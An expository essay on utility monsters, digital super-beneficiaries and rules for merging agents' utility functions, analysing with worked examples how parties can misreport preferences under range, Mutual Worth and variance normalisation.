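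A monster in agony would do even better if the worse off get priority than if utilities are simply added together. Chappell mentions Theron Pummer's "Priority Monster", a being so much worse off than everyone else that relieving its suffering slightly could justify greatly harming all of them. An anonymous referee gave Chappell a milder case. The monster is at −220 and nine other individuals are at −200. There are ten resources, each of which can relieve the monster's suffering by two points or someone else's by one. Distributing them equally leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199, while giving the monster everything brings all ten to −200. The second option has the higher total and leaves everyone equally well off, but some people prefer the first because it gives everybody something. Chappell disagrees, arguing that it is unfair to treat greater needs like lesser ones.

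### Digital minds

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that engineers may one day be able to build a being like the monster in Nozick's thought experiment. They prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing, and they distinguish it from a "super-patient", whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status. They describe nine routes to superhuman welfare and argue that at least one is likely to work.

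Several of the routes rely on ordinary properties of software. Anyone with enough hardware can copy a digital mind, so a few minds could quickly become a vast population. Each may also need far fewer resources than a human does. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as many months of life. Digital minds could also think thousands or perhaps millions of times faster than we do, and so fit many years of experience into one year. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains from buying more speed to be close to linear until the hardware nears its physical limits. If so, diminishing returns would do little to limit such a mind's claims over that range.

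A designer could also change what a mind feels, for example by leaving out the boredom and tolerance that evolution gave humans and that wear down most pleasures. Evolution also had reason to make the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, because an animal can lose all its chances to reproduce in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal gains it nearly as much. An engineered mind could have pleasures as intense as the worst pains.

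Other theories of wellbeing suggest other ways to create minds with more of it. If wellbeing consists in satisfied preferences, a designer could create a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist, or could try to make its preferences extremely strong. If wellbeing includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of those too. Size could also matter. If welfare grows more slowly than building costs as minds get larger, many tiny minds produce the most welfare for a given budget, and if it grows faster, a few giant ones do. It would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient.

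The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this list treats two claims as one. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but rapid copying shows only that digital minds could outweigh us collectively. The difference matters in a merger, because a party that speaks for a billion ordinary minds is making a different claim from one that says it feels a billion times as much. The other parties can check the first claim by counting minds, although they still have to decide whether exact copies count separately.

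If super-beneficiaries already exist, simple utilitarianism implies that we should give them everything and let humanity die out once we are no longer useful. Shulman and Bostrom stress that other views face a milder version of the problem. Suppose a state pays every citizen the same basic income and its digital citizens multiply. To stay affordable, the payment would eventually fall below what a human needs to live. They look for a compromise by comparing three policies:

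- Humans get all resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get all resources.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and humans get 0.01%.

The third policy is about 99.99% as good as the second by the utilitarian standard. It may also be more than 90% as good as the first by an ordinary human standard, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01% of its wealth would far exceed everything humans have today. The compromise works because total welfare rises almost in proportion to resources, while human wants can almost be satisfied. The second policy still has the higher total utility, by about 0.01%, so the human share has to come from an agreement or a separate principle.

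That agreement would be hard to keep, because digital minds would eventually outnumber and outpace humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds so that a large majority want to uphold it, and they discuss whether it is wrong to design a mind so that it will consent. They also consider limits on copying, such as quotas, a bond that covers each new mind's needs, or a rule that anyone who makes copies must share one vote with them. They ask whether we would accept the same limits for humans who could reproduce as fast as digital minds.

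### Preferences and feelings

When utility only represents preferences, the idea of a utility monster looks like a category error. The monster is supposed to get more utility than others from the same resources, but the scale of each party's utility numbers is arbitrary, so preferences alone can't make one party a monster. Shulman and Bostrom accept this point, which is why they call superhumanly strong preferences more problematic than preferences that take few resources to satisfy.

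The objection doesn't apply to Nozick's original case because the entries in his table measure pleasure and happiness. If a creature's pain became twice as intense, it would feel different to the creature, even if the creature went on making the same choices. Its pain and ours both have an intensity, though we may have no good way to compare them.

Preference monsters can return once the parties adopt a common unit. If they measure utility against a yardstick good, for example, one party may gain far more utility from a galaxy than another does. That party is then a monster relative to the chosen convention, which the others can object to. Some people also think that desires have a real strength that choices don't reveal. Shulman and Bostrom mention the "emotional gloss" on a desire as one of the features we use to judge its strength in ourselves and others.

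An AI that wants paperclips may have preferences but no feelings. If its preferences have no strength beyond what its choices reveal, a merger that ignores its claims about scale does it no injustice. Cases involving parties that have or might have feelings are harder.

### Telling a real monster from a pretender

A rule based only on reports must treat identical reports the same way. If a real utility monster and an ordinary party both claim three times the usual intensity, the rule can give both triple weight, the usual weight, or something in between.

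In the square-root model, suppose two parties divide a stock, and one claims to get three times as much wellbeing as the other from any given amount. To maximise total wellbeing, the claimant should get 90% of the stock if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. If only one claimant in ten is telling the truth and nobody can tell which, claimants get on average 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 times as much wellbeing as the other party from the same amount. Giving every claimant 1.2² / (1 + 1.2²) = 59% of the stock then maximises expected total wellbeing. Real utility monsters get much less than 90%, and pretenders still gain from lying because they get more than 50%.

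Ignoring intensity altogether would stop pretenders from gaining but leave real monsters with only 50%. Shulman and Bostrom criticise rules that give every agent an "equal say" on similar grounds. Such a rule might give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind, and it ignores the emotional side of desire. It also gives powerful agents no more weight than weak ones, so the powerful may refuse to join. Weights based on bargaining power would give them a reason to join, and would stop super-beneficiaries from getting more than their power could secure. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that this comes close to "might makes right", and it offers nothing to a creature in agony that has no power.

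Better evidence of how strong each party's preferences are would ease the conflict, but the parties' choices won't provide it. A real monster and a pretender with the same preferences would accept and refuse the same deals. Even a great sacrifice shows only that the party cared less about what it gave up than about what it got in return.

Physical facts are more useful. An inspector could count the minds a party runs, measure their speed and work out how much energy each needs. A party that claims a thousand years of experience per calendar year must have hardware that can produce it. These checks could confirm claims based on the number of minds, their speed or their energy needs, provided the parties agree on how much a year of such experience is worth.

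It would be harder to check how intense each moment feels. Inspectors could look for signs of stress or joy, or for architecture that some theories associate with consciousness. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, gives the example of a global workspace, a structure that makes information available throughout a system. But such a structure is mainly evidence about whether a system feels anything, and much less about how much it feels. *Digital Minds* also notes that some AI researchers have been trying to build systems with these markers to make them more capable, so a marker may be there for reasons unrelated to welfare. Shulman and Bostrom add that many theories of consciousness, once specific enough to apply to computers, seem to count extremely simple programs as conscious, so a pretender might pass such a test with a very simple program.

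Records from before anyone proposed the merger would be harder to fake than a party's testimony now. Its claim would have better support if its designers had documented strong and lasting reactions to gains and losses when nothing depended on the result. But to turn those reactions into a numerical weight, the parties would still need a theory of how reactions relate to feelings, and it would have to hold for minds built very differently from one another.

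## Linear and satiable claims when every report is put on a zero-to-one scale

Parties that can't check each other's claims about intensity may decide to discard them. The usual method is zero-one normalisation, which rescales each report so that the party's worst outcome counts 0 and its best counts 1:

normalised utility of x = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst)).

Economists use the term "relative utilitarianism" for the rule that adds up utilities after each party's report is put on a zero-to-one scale. Aziz describes this as shifting the concern from how much utility a party gets to what fraction of its greatest possible utility it gets.

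A multiplier appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula, so it cancels. If a cake has one unit of strawberry and one of vanilla, the reports 4s + v and 400s + 100v both become (4s + v)/5. Real differences in intensity cancel too. In the square-root model, a utility monster with a k of 100 has the same normalised function as an ordinary person and gets the same share.

### The case for the zero-one scale

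Harsanyi's axioms allow almost any weights, so justifying equal weights on a zero-one scale takes further assumptions, which Dhillon and Mertens (1999) supplied in *Relative Utilitarianism*. They started from five conditions that, by Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, no rule for combining individual rankings can satisfy together. The group's ranking must be complete and transitive, it must respect unanimity, and no single person may dictate it. Under the fifth condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, the group's choice from a menu may depend only on people's preferences among the options on that menu. Dhillon and Mertens weakened these conditions, chiefly by dropping the part of independence that makes the group ignore how intense preferences are. They proved that relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies the weakened conditions, and that none of those conditions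 is redundant.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, use an example of Pearce's to show why independence is too strong a requirement. Five kindergarten children face two options. Under the first, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five prefer the first option. Under independence, the group cannot consider what those four would think of dying themselves, because neither option includes their deaths.

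If we measure each child's utility over every conceivable outcome, with death at 0, losing one toy barely lowers it, so the second option scores nearly 5 and the first scores 4. But if we normalise over only the two available options, each child's preferred option counts 1 and the other 0, so the first option wins 4 to 1. Peitler and Schlag give axioms for both versions. Dhillon and Mertens characterised the version that uses every possible outcome.

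The choice between them also affects what a party can gain by lying. Suppose two parties with linear utility are dividing 100 galaxies, and both rank getting no galaxies halfway between the destruction of everything and getting all 100. If the scale includes destruction, each galaxy is worth 1/200 to each party. A party that claims destruction is no worse than getting nothing halves its reported range, so each galaxy counts as 1/100 for it, and the merged agent gives it all of them. The lie is risky because the merged agent will then take less care to avoid destruction.

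*Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* (Börgers and Choo, 2017) derives relative utilitarianism from simpler assumptions. Besides unanimity, it assumes that the exchange rate between two parties' utilities depends only on those two parties' preferences, that this rate stays the same when the only change is in how people value options that everybody regards as equivalent to gambles over the other options, and that the group treats all parties alike. These results cover what a group should do with its members' true preferences, but not whether the members would report them truthfully.

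### Pretending to be easy to satisfy

After normalisation, a party can still make direction claims and shape claims. With several goods, a direction claim carries some risk, because a party that raises its reported value for one good must lower it for another. *It's Not All Black and White* (2025) studies a version in which each agent's values add up to a fixed total and each good goes to whoever reports the highest value. It proves that an agent who knows nothing about the other reports has no lie that can help and can never hurt. But with three or more goods, an agent who knows just one other agent's report does have such a lie. The agent can move points from a good that it would lose anyway to one that it might win.

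Shape claims are easier to exploit. Suppose two parties divide one unit of a resource, so that each party's worst outcome is getting none of it and its best is getting all of it. The second party reports linear utility. If the first party's reported utility from a share x is r(x), the rule picks the x that maximises

r(x) + (1 − x).

The second party loses 1 in reported utility for each unit it gives up. The first party therefore keeps receiving more of the resource as long as its reported utility rises by more than 1 for each unit it gains.

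When one unit of a stock is divided between two agents to maximize the sum of their reports, an agent with a linear report adds 1 to the sum per unit it receives. If the other agent reports √x, its report rises at a rate of 1/(2√x), which falls to 1 at x = 1/4, so it gets a quarter of the stock. If it instead claims linear utility up to 0.9 units and none beyond that, its report rises at a rate of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 until it is sated, so it gets 0.9. If it reports linear utility over the whole stock, both reports change at the same rate and every division ties.

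| First party's claim | Its share against a linear partner |
|---|---|
| √x | 0.25 |
| x to the power 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Linear, sated at 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear, sated at 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Linear, sated at 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Linear throughout | tie |

Every normalised report rises by exactly 1 between the worst outcome and the best, so if a party claims a shorter range, each unit in that range counts for more. A smoothly concave report such as √x also rises steeply at first, but it then flattens, so later units count for less. Even a party whose report is nearly linear, such as x to the power 0.99, gets only about 37% of the stock. A party gets the most by claiming that every unit matters equally until just before the end and that the remainder is worthless. Small changes to the claim near the end have a large effect, since a party that says it is sated at 0.999 gets nearly everything, while one that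 says it is never sated only ties. Börgers and Choo note that relative utilitarianism is discontinuous in general, and that an arbitrarily small change in preferences can turn complete indifference into a strict preference for one option.

On a zero-to-one scale, a party whose utility has a short range gains weight even when nobody lies. Peitler and Schlag consider a firm that can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. Economists usually compare such policies by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. With separate prices, students get a surplus of $10,000 and adults $61,250. With the single price, they get $2,500 and $80,000, so the single price has the higher total. If the good were free, students would get $40,000 and adults $245,000. Dividing each group's surplus by these amounts puts it on a zero-to-one scale,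 where switching from separate prices to the single price lowers the students' utility from 0.25 to 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are the same size, separate prices now have the higher total, because a dollar of surplus counts about six times as much when it goes to the students.

A party that truly wants only 0.3 of the stock has no reason to lie to a linear partner, since an honest report gets it the full 0.3. The problem arises when a party that wants all of the stock pretends to be satiable. If its true utility is √x, an honest report gets it 0.25 of the stock and a true utility of 0.5, while claiming to be sated at 0.9 gets it 0.9 of the stock and a true utility of about 0.95.

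A false satiation point can backfire. If the stock turns out to be twice as large as the parties thought when they fixed the merged utility function, the liar gets none of the second unit. The merged agent will also take risks that the liar dislikes. It would swap a sure share of 0.5 for a coin flip between 0.9 and 0.15 because the flip has a slightly higher average share, but the swap would lower the √x party's true expected utility from 0.71 to 0.67.

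### The undercutting race

The second party can use the same trick. Suppose both want as much as possible, and the first claims to be sated at 0.9. If the second claims to be sated at 0.89, its reported utility rises slightly faster, so the rule serves it first. It gets 0.89 and leaves 0.11. The first party then does better by claiming 0.88. Each party gains by claiming slightly less than the other, as long as the other's claim is above one half.

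The parties stop changing their claims when both claim to be sated at 1/2, and each gets half. This is the only stable pair of satiation claims. A party that lowered its claim to 0.4 would be sure of only 0.4. One that raised its claim to 0.6 would have the flatter report, so the other party would get 0.5 first, leaving it the same half as before.

A claim of 1/2 guarantees the claimant half of the stock against any concave report. The claimant's report rises at a rate of 2 until the claimant has half. The other party could take some of that half only if its own report still rose faster than 2 after it had received half of the stock itself. A concave report that did so would have risen faster than 2 from the start and would already have passed the maximum of 1. With n parties, the same reasoning guarantees 1/n of the stock to anyone who claims to be sated at 1/n.

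Equal shares may produce a lower total utility than honest reports would. If one party's true utility is √x and the other's is linear, honest reports give them 1/4 and 3/4, and their true normalised utilities add up to 1.25. An equal split gives 0.71 + 0.50 = 1.21. The total falls only slightly, but the linear party's utility drops from 0.75 to 0.50, while the other's rises from 0.50 to 0.71.

### Markets with equal budgets

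Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, extended this result to any number of agents dividing any number of goods. Each agent reports a utility function, and relative utilitarianism picks the division. The reports must be increasing and concave, so no agent can claim that having more makes it worse off or that its returns grow as it gets more. Sobel proved that every constrained equal-income market outcome for the agents' true utilities is a Nash equilibrium outcome of this game, meaning that some set of reports produces it and no agent can do better by changing its own report alone. Under further conditions, these are the only outcomes that equilibria without randomised reports can produce. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, had proved a similar result for a class of two-party bargaining rules.

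In an equal-income market, each party gets the same budget and buys the bundle it likes best, at prices that make total purchases match the supply. With a single good, everyone can afford the same amount, so each party gets an equal share. In the constrained version, no agent may plan to buy more of a good than exists (Kıbrıs 2002, *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*).

The cake with one unit of each flavour shows how the theorem works. The first party's true utility is 4s + v and the second's is s + v. Suppose each flavour costs $1 per unit and each party has $1. The first party buys all the strawberry. The second likes both flavours equally and is content to buy the vanilla. The parties can reach the same outcome under relative utilitarianism if each claims to be sated by any bundle worth $1, which is half the value of the cake. The rule then satisfies both completely by giving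 each a bundle worth $1. Neither can get a bundle worth more by lying, for the same reason that neither could get more than half of a single good. Many divisions satisfy both claims, so the parties also need a tie-breaking rule that selects the one they would have bought.

Other prices lead to other equilibria. Suppose strawberry costs $4 and vanilla $1, and each party has $2.50. The second party buys all the vanilla, the most it can buy, and spends the remaining $1.50 on 3/8 of the strawberry. The first party buys the other 5/8. The first party's utility is 2.5 instead of 4, and the second party's is 1.375 instead of 1. Every strawberry price between $1 and $4 gives an equilibrium between these two. In all of them, each party does at least as well as it would with half of each flavour, because it could have afforded that bundle.

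Sobel's result suggests that parties can lie and still reach an orderly division, but they can't use it to work out which equilibrium to expect or how to find it. With one good, each can claim 1/2 without knowing anything about the other, but with several goods, a party has to know the market prices. These depend on everyone's true preferences, which the reports no longer reveal. Budgets are also equal by construction, so a party that could win most of the stock in a war has little reason to take part.

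### Normalising from the default point

Stuart Armstrong proposed a different zero and one to take account of power. The forum post *Gains from trade* gives the example of a galactic republic that meets a slug owning perhaps one leaf. If the two normalise their utilities over all possible outcomes and add them, a large fraction of the galaxy's production goes to the slug. Armstrong's Mutual Worth rule instead sets each party's 0 at what it gets if they make no deal (the default point) and its 1 at what it would get if it controlled all of the other party's decisions.

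The republic can gain at most a leaf, so the rule stretches that gain to fill the whole range from 0 to 1, which gives the leaf enormous weight. The rule shrinks the slug's possible gain of a galaxy to the same range. The republic's preferences therefore dominate the sum, as we would expect from its power.

In the comments, the writer Wei Dai gave two counterexamples. In the first, Alice and Bob each own one unit of a resource. Alice's utility is linear. Bob's rises at the same rate as Alice's up to 1 unit, then at one ninth of that rate until it levels off at 1.1, when he has 1.9 units. If Bob controlled everything, his utility would rise only from 1 to 1.1, so the rule multiplies his utility function by 10. Between 1 and 1.9 units, his normalised utility then rises at 10/9 per unit, compared with 1 for Alice, so he ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units. On the original scale, Bob gains only 0.1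 from the extra 0.9 units, while Alice loses nine tenths of what she owned.

Armstrong accepted the calculation but replied that Bob benefits from his low best case, not from diminishing returns. To show this, Armstrong changed Alice's function so that it jumps to 2 when she has 1.05 units. Alice then gets 1.05 and Bob 0.95, because a small transfer now gives Alice her entire possible gain. With Alice's original function, a linear Bob could also get 1.9 units by claiming to be sated at that amount.

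Dai's second counterexample involves Alice and Carol, who both have linear utility. If Alice owns 1.01 units and Carol 0.99, Alice can gain at most 0.99 and Carol at most 1.01. Each unit therefore counts 1/0.99 for Alice and 1/1.01 for Carol, so Alice gets everything. If Carol had brought slightly more than Alice, she would have got everything instead. Another commenter added that Alice might have to refuse a gift. If someone offered Alice 1 more unit and Carol 1.04 more, both would be richer before the merger, but Carol would own 2.03 units to Alice's 2.01 and would get everything.

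Armstrong replied that any rule that maximises a sum has this problem when the Pareto frontier is a straight line, as with the all-or-nothing result for raw sums. Armstrong added that the straight stretches are probably short because real preferences are complex. Armstrong's main defence is that parties should choose a rule before they know whom they will meet. If a party is equally likely to be on either side of a deal, it expects half of the total normalised gain, and the Mutual Worth rule maximises that total. The party can therefore accept some losing deals in exchange for the winning ones.

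Dai replied with an example in which Alice knows a little more about her future partners. She thinks she is equally likely to meet Carol, who is slightly richer than she is, or Dave, who owns almost nothing. All three have linear utility. Alice then has a 50% chance of losing everything and a 50% chance of gaining very little. Armstrong agreed that Alice would prefer a different rule, and said that the argument assumed maximum ignorance about future partners. That is a demanding assumption, since most parties have some idea whether they are richer than their likely partners.

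Armstrong also offered a version that allows only deals in which neither party loses. *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* (Pivato 2007) analyses a closely related rule, which runs each party's scale from the status quo to the most it could get without making anyone else worse off. Pivato proves that, for a certain class of random series of future bargains in which parties are equally likely to occupy each role, this rule gives them the highest expected utility of any rule unaffected by rescaling. Letting parties veto deals that would make them worse off also rules out both of Dai's counterexamples, because neither Alice nor Carol can gain from handing over resources she values.

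Even without a veto, undercutting could have much the same effect. Under the Mutual Worth rule, the less a party claims it could still gain, the more each of its units counts. If Alice says that 0.01 more units would sate her, each of her units counts for 100, including the ones she already has, and a linear Bob can't take any of them. Bob can respond by claiming an even smaller possible gain. As both claims shrink towards zero, so does the amount that changes hands, and the parties end up keeping what they brought.

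### Threshold claims

Sobel's result and the guaranteed half both require concave utility, which some parties don't have. The mailing-list post *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes two AIs much like the earlier rivals who each needed 90% of the universe for paperclips or staples, except that each needs only 60%. At most one can succeed, and both fail if, for instance, each converts half of the universe.

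Normalisation changes nothing here because both functions already run from 0 to 1. Suppose a merged agent could pursue either 60% paperclips, with a 0.81 probability of success, or 60% staples, with a 0.80 probability. To maximise the sum, it would make only paperclips, and the staple AI would get nothing because its goal was slightly harder. If the staple AI could foresee this, it would refuse to merge, though both AIs might still accept a coin flip, as in the 90% case.

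A party with linear utility can also pretend to have a threshold. Suppose its partner makes the safe claim of being sated at 1/2, and the liar says that it needs 0.99 of the stock and that anything less is worthless. If the liar gets 0.99, the partner still gets 0.01, which counts as 0.02, and the total is 1.02. If the partner gets its half, the liar's half counts for nothing and the total is 1, so the rule gives the liar 0.99. A lower satiation point doesn't help the partner unless it is low enough for the rule to satisfy both parties.

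The partner's best answer is to claim a threshold too. If both say they need more than half, the rule can satisfy only one of them, and the total is the same whichever it picks. Even a small concession then breaks the tie against the side that makes it. Suppose the paperclip AI admits that 40% of the universe would be worth 0.01 to it, while the staple AI insists that 40% would be worth nothing. Giving 60% to staples and 40% to paperclips scores 1.01, and the reverse scores 1, so the paperclip AI's honesty leaves it with the smaller share.

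The parties could prevent false threshold claims by accepting only concave reports, but real threshold maximisers would then have to misreport. If Dai's two AIs each had to claim linear utility up to 60%, every division between 40–60 and 60–40 would tie. The merged agent might then split the universe evenly, which would give both AIs zero utility.

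## Limits on the total or the variance of a report

A merged agent must also choose between options that it can't divide, such as which of three star systems to settle first. Each party reports one number per option, and the merged agent picks the option with the highest total. Without a limit on the numbers, whoever reports the largest ones decides the outcome, as with a raw sum over resources. The parties could cap each number, the combined size of the numbers, or the sum of their squares. Any of these caps stops a party from inflating its whole report, but the party can still choose which options get its largest numbers, and the best choice depends on the kind of cap.

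### How a small party's report changes the outcome

Consider a party whose report is small compared with everyone else's combined. It changes the outcome only when two options are nearly tied for first place. Suppose the others put option B slightly ahead of option A. The party reverses the decision if it puts A ahead of B by more than the others' margin. If it has no idea what that margin will be, the chance of a reversal is proportional to the difference that it reports, r(A) − r(B). The reversal gains it the true difference, u(A) − u(B). Its expected gain from this pair of options is therefore proportional to

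(r(A) − r(B)) × (u(A) − u(B)).

If the party reports the two options in the wrong order, the product is negative, because its report sometimes makes the worse option win.

Now assume that every pair of options is equally likely to be in a close race, and add up the gains over all pairs. We can choose the zero of the party's true utility function so that its utilities add up to 0, which changes none of its preferences. The total gain is then proportional to

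r₁u₁ + r₂u₂ + … + rₘuₘ,

where m is the number of options. We can call this sum the report's payoff. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, use the same reasoning to measure the influence of an honest report. Keeping r and u separate lets us use it for dishonest ones too.

### The best report under each limit

Suppose a party's true utilities for three options are (5, 1, −6), which add up to 0.

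If each number must lie between 0 and 1, the honest report is (1, 0.64, 0), because the middle option is 7/11 of the way from the worst to the best. Its payoff is 5 × 1 + 1 × 0.64 = 5.64. But raising the number for any option with positive utility increases the payoff, so the party should raise it to the cap. The best report is (1, 1, 0), in which the party claims to like the middle option as much as its favourite, and its payoff is 6.

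Suppose instead that the absolute values of the numbers may add up to at most 12. The honest report (5, 1, −6) uses all 12 points and has a payoff of 62. Each point against the worst option adds 6 to the payoff, while a point for the favourite adds 5 and a point for the middle option adds 1. The party should therefore report (0, 0, −12), for a payoff of 72. If the rules forbid negative numbers, it should put all 12 points on its favourite, for a payoff of 60, compared with 41 for spreading the points honestly. The rule then becomes an ordinary election in which everyone votes for one option.

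Finally, suppose the squares of the numbers may add up to at most 62, an allowance the honest report again uses exactly. The larger a number already is, the more of the allowance it takes to increase it further. The party does best when a little more allowance would add the same payoff on every option, which happens when its reported numbers are proportional to its true utilities. The honest report therefore has the highest payoff of any permitted report, 62. Reporting (3.2, 3.2, −6.4), which treats the first two options alike, has a payoff of about 58, and using the whole allowance against the worst option has a payoff of about 47.

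| Limit | Honest report | Payoff | Best report | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each number between 0 and 1 | (1, 0.64, 0) | 5.64 | (1, 1, 0) | 6 |
| Sizes add up to at most 12 | (5, 1, −6) | 62 | (0, 0, −12) | 72 |
| Squares add up to at most 62 | (5, 1, −6) | 62 | (5, 1, −6) | 62 |

The payoffs in different rows use different allowances, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.

### Overstating in elections

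In score voting, each voter gives every candidate a number within a fixed range, and the candidate with the highest total wins. In approval voting, each voter approves or disapproves of each candidate. The calculation above implies that a strategic voter who knows nothing about the others will treat a score ballot as an approval ballot, giving the top score to every candidate they consider better than average and the bottom score to the rest. This hides the differences among the candidates the voter likes, just as a party hides the differences among its liked outcomes when it pretends to be satiable.

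Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, proved a general version for large elections. They call a ballot extremal if it differs from an abstention and no mixture of other available ballots can reproduce it. If two rules that add up points have the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, the rules are equivalent when voters are strategic. A score ballot with intermediate scores is a mixture of approval ballots, so the finer scale makes no difference to strategic voters.

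Exaggerating can hurt the voters who do it. Suppose nine voters have true scores of (1, 0.64, 0) for three options, and a tenth has (0, 1, 0.5). If all are honest, option 1 beats option 2 by 9 to 6.76. If the nine all raise their middle score to 1, and the tenth reports (0, 1, 0), option 2 wins by 10 to 9. The nine then lose their favourite, even though each made the best choice they could without information.

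Nuñez and Laslier's equivalence does not hold for small electorates. *Overstating*, a related working paper, finds that strategic voters need not exaggerate when there are few of them, though offering them more grades has little effect on who can win. A merger between two or three AIs is closer to this case. Both papers also study ideal strategic voters, while real voters may give middling scores out of honesty or habit. An AI that computes the best report for its goals would have less reason to give such scores.

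### Variance normalisation

The variance of a report is the average squared distance of its numbers from their mean. If we shift a report so that its numbers add up to 0, the sum of their squares equals the variance times the number of options. Variance normalisation rescales reports to give every party the same variance, which has the same effect as a cap on the sum of squares that every party uses in full.

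Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend this method mainly for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, although they think their arguments also bear on comparisons between people. They start from a principle of equal say, under which theories in which the person has equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. A party to a merger can have a legitimate complaint about being ignored, so the principle is less vulnerable there to the objection one might raise that nobody can be unfair to a theory.

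They compare six ways to put theories on a common scale:

| Method | What it makes equal |
|---|---|
| Range | distance from the worst option to the best |
| Max-mean | distance from the average to the best |
| Mean-min | distance from the worst to the average |
| Variance | average squared distance from the mean |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | average distance from the median option |
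| Mean absolute difference | average distance between two random options |

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested max-mean and Amartya Sen suggested a version of mean-min, both while arguing against the range method. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both methods for scaling a theory differently from its mirror image, in which the high and low ratings are swapped. Suppose one theory rates nine options at 1 and a tenth at 0, and another rates the nine at 0 and the tenth at 1. The best option is 0.1 above average on the first theory and 0.9 above average on the second. Max-mean therefore stretches the first theory's scale nine times as much as the second's, and mean-min does the opposite.

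The range method, also called zero-one normalisation, gives too much influence to theories that sort everything into two groups. In one example, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer at the door. She has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both scales have the same length, the gap between lying and not lying on the absolutist theory counts as much as the gap between those two extremes on the utilitarian one. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, and would have to even if her credence in the absolutist theory were one in a hundred million.

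Variance normalisation reduces this advantage. For example, with 100 options, one party might rate half of them at 0 and half at 1, which gives a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 0.5. Another might rate one option at 0, one at 1 and the other 98 at 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.07. After normalisation, the distance between best and worst is about seven times as large for the second party. A party that pushes all its numbers to the extremes raises its variance, so the rule shrinks its report more.

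Examples like these also favour the two methods based on average distances, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give two formal arguments for choosing between the methods. The first treats a report as a point in space, with one coordinate per option. A party that rates every option the same has no influence, so they measure a party's influence by the distance from its report to the nearest uniform report. With two options, that distance is 3.54 for the report (−4, 1) and only 0.71 for (3, 4). For ordinary straight-line distance, equalising these distances is equivalent to equalising the variances.

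Other definitions of distance support other methods. Measuring distance by the largest difference on any single option gives the range method, and adding up the differences on all the options gives the mean absolute deviation from the median. These two methods and variance normalisation match the three caps described earlier. Range normalisation rewards parties for reporting extreme numbers, the median method rewards them for putting everything on one option, and variance normalisation rewards them for reporting truthfully. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that geometry alone does not settle which distance is right. Parties have a further reason to choose variance because, unlike moral theories, they can lie.

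Their second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that a vote decides an election when we know nothing about the other votes. They ask how much a party gains, on average, from a tiny increase in its weight. An honest party's reported and true differences are the same, so its gain from each pair of options is proportional to the square of the difference. Averaged over all pairs, this is proportional to the variance. Parties with equal variance therefore gain equally, if we measure their gains on the normalised scale. If we count only the chance of changing the decision, and not how much the change matters, the same argument supports equalising the mean absolute difference. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find it more natural to include how much the change matters. They tentatively conclude that equalising variance is best, because it is the only method that both arguments support.

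The parties must also decide which options to include when they calculate the variance. If they normalise separately for each decision, the merged agent's choices can form a cycle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories, which we can read as parties with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

| Option | Party R (0.4) | Party S (0.3) | Party T (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
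| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When only two options are available, normalisation removes all information about each party's preferences except which option it prefers. The merged agent chooses B over A by 0.7 to 0.3, C over B by 0.7 to 0.3, and A over C by 0.6 to 0.4.

To avoid cycles, the parties can normalise once over every decision they might face, weighting each by how likely it is, but then they need to agree on the probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that people assign different probabilities, and reply that any group that wants consistent joint preferences has to settle on one set anyway. That reply is fair if the parties are honest, but the choice of probabilities also affects whether a party can gain by lying.

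### When parties disagree about which options can win

Variance normalisation is strategy-proof for small parties, meaning that none can gain by misreporting, as long as they all share the beliefs used in the rule. Suppose the rule assigns option j a probability pⱼ of being a serious contender and weights the options by these probabilities when calculating the variance. If the chance of a close race between two options is proportional to the product of their probabilities, any small party that agrees with the rule's probabilities still does best by reporting honestly.

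A party that assigns different probabilities, qⱼ, does best by reporting numbers proportional to

(qⱼ / pⱼ) × (uⱼ − ū),

where ū is its average true utility, weighted by its own probabilities. It exaggerates its feelings about the options that it thinks are more likely to matter than the rule assumes, and understates the rest.

The rule treats all three options as equally likely contenders, but the party with utilities (5, 1, −6) may be sure that option 3 can't win. It then won't want to use any of its allowance opposing option 3, so it reports about (5.6, −5.6, 0). The difference between its reported utilities for options 1 and 2 rises from 4 to 11.1, which makes the party nearly three times as likely to decide between them. Even if it gave option 3 a 10% chance, it would report about (6.4, −2.4, −4.0), turning its mild support for option 2 into opposition.

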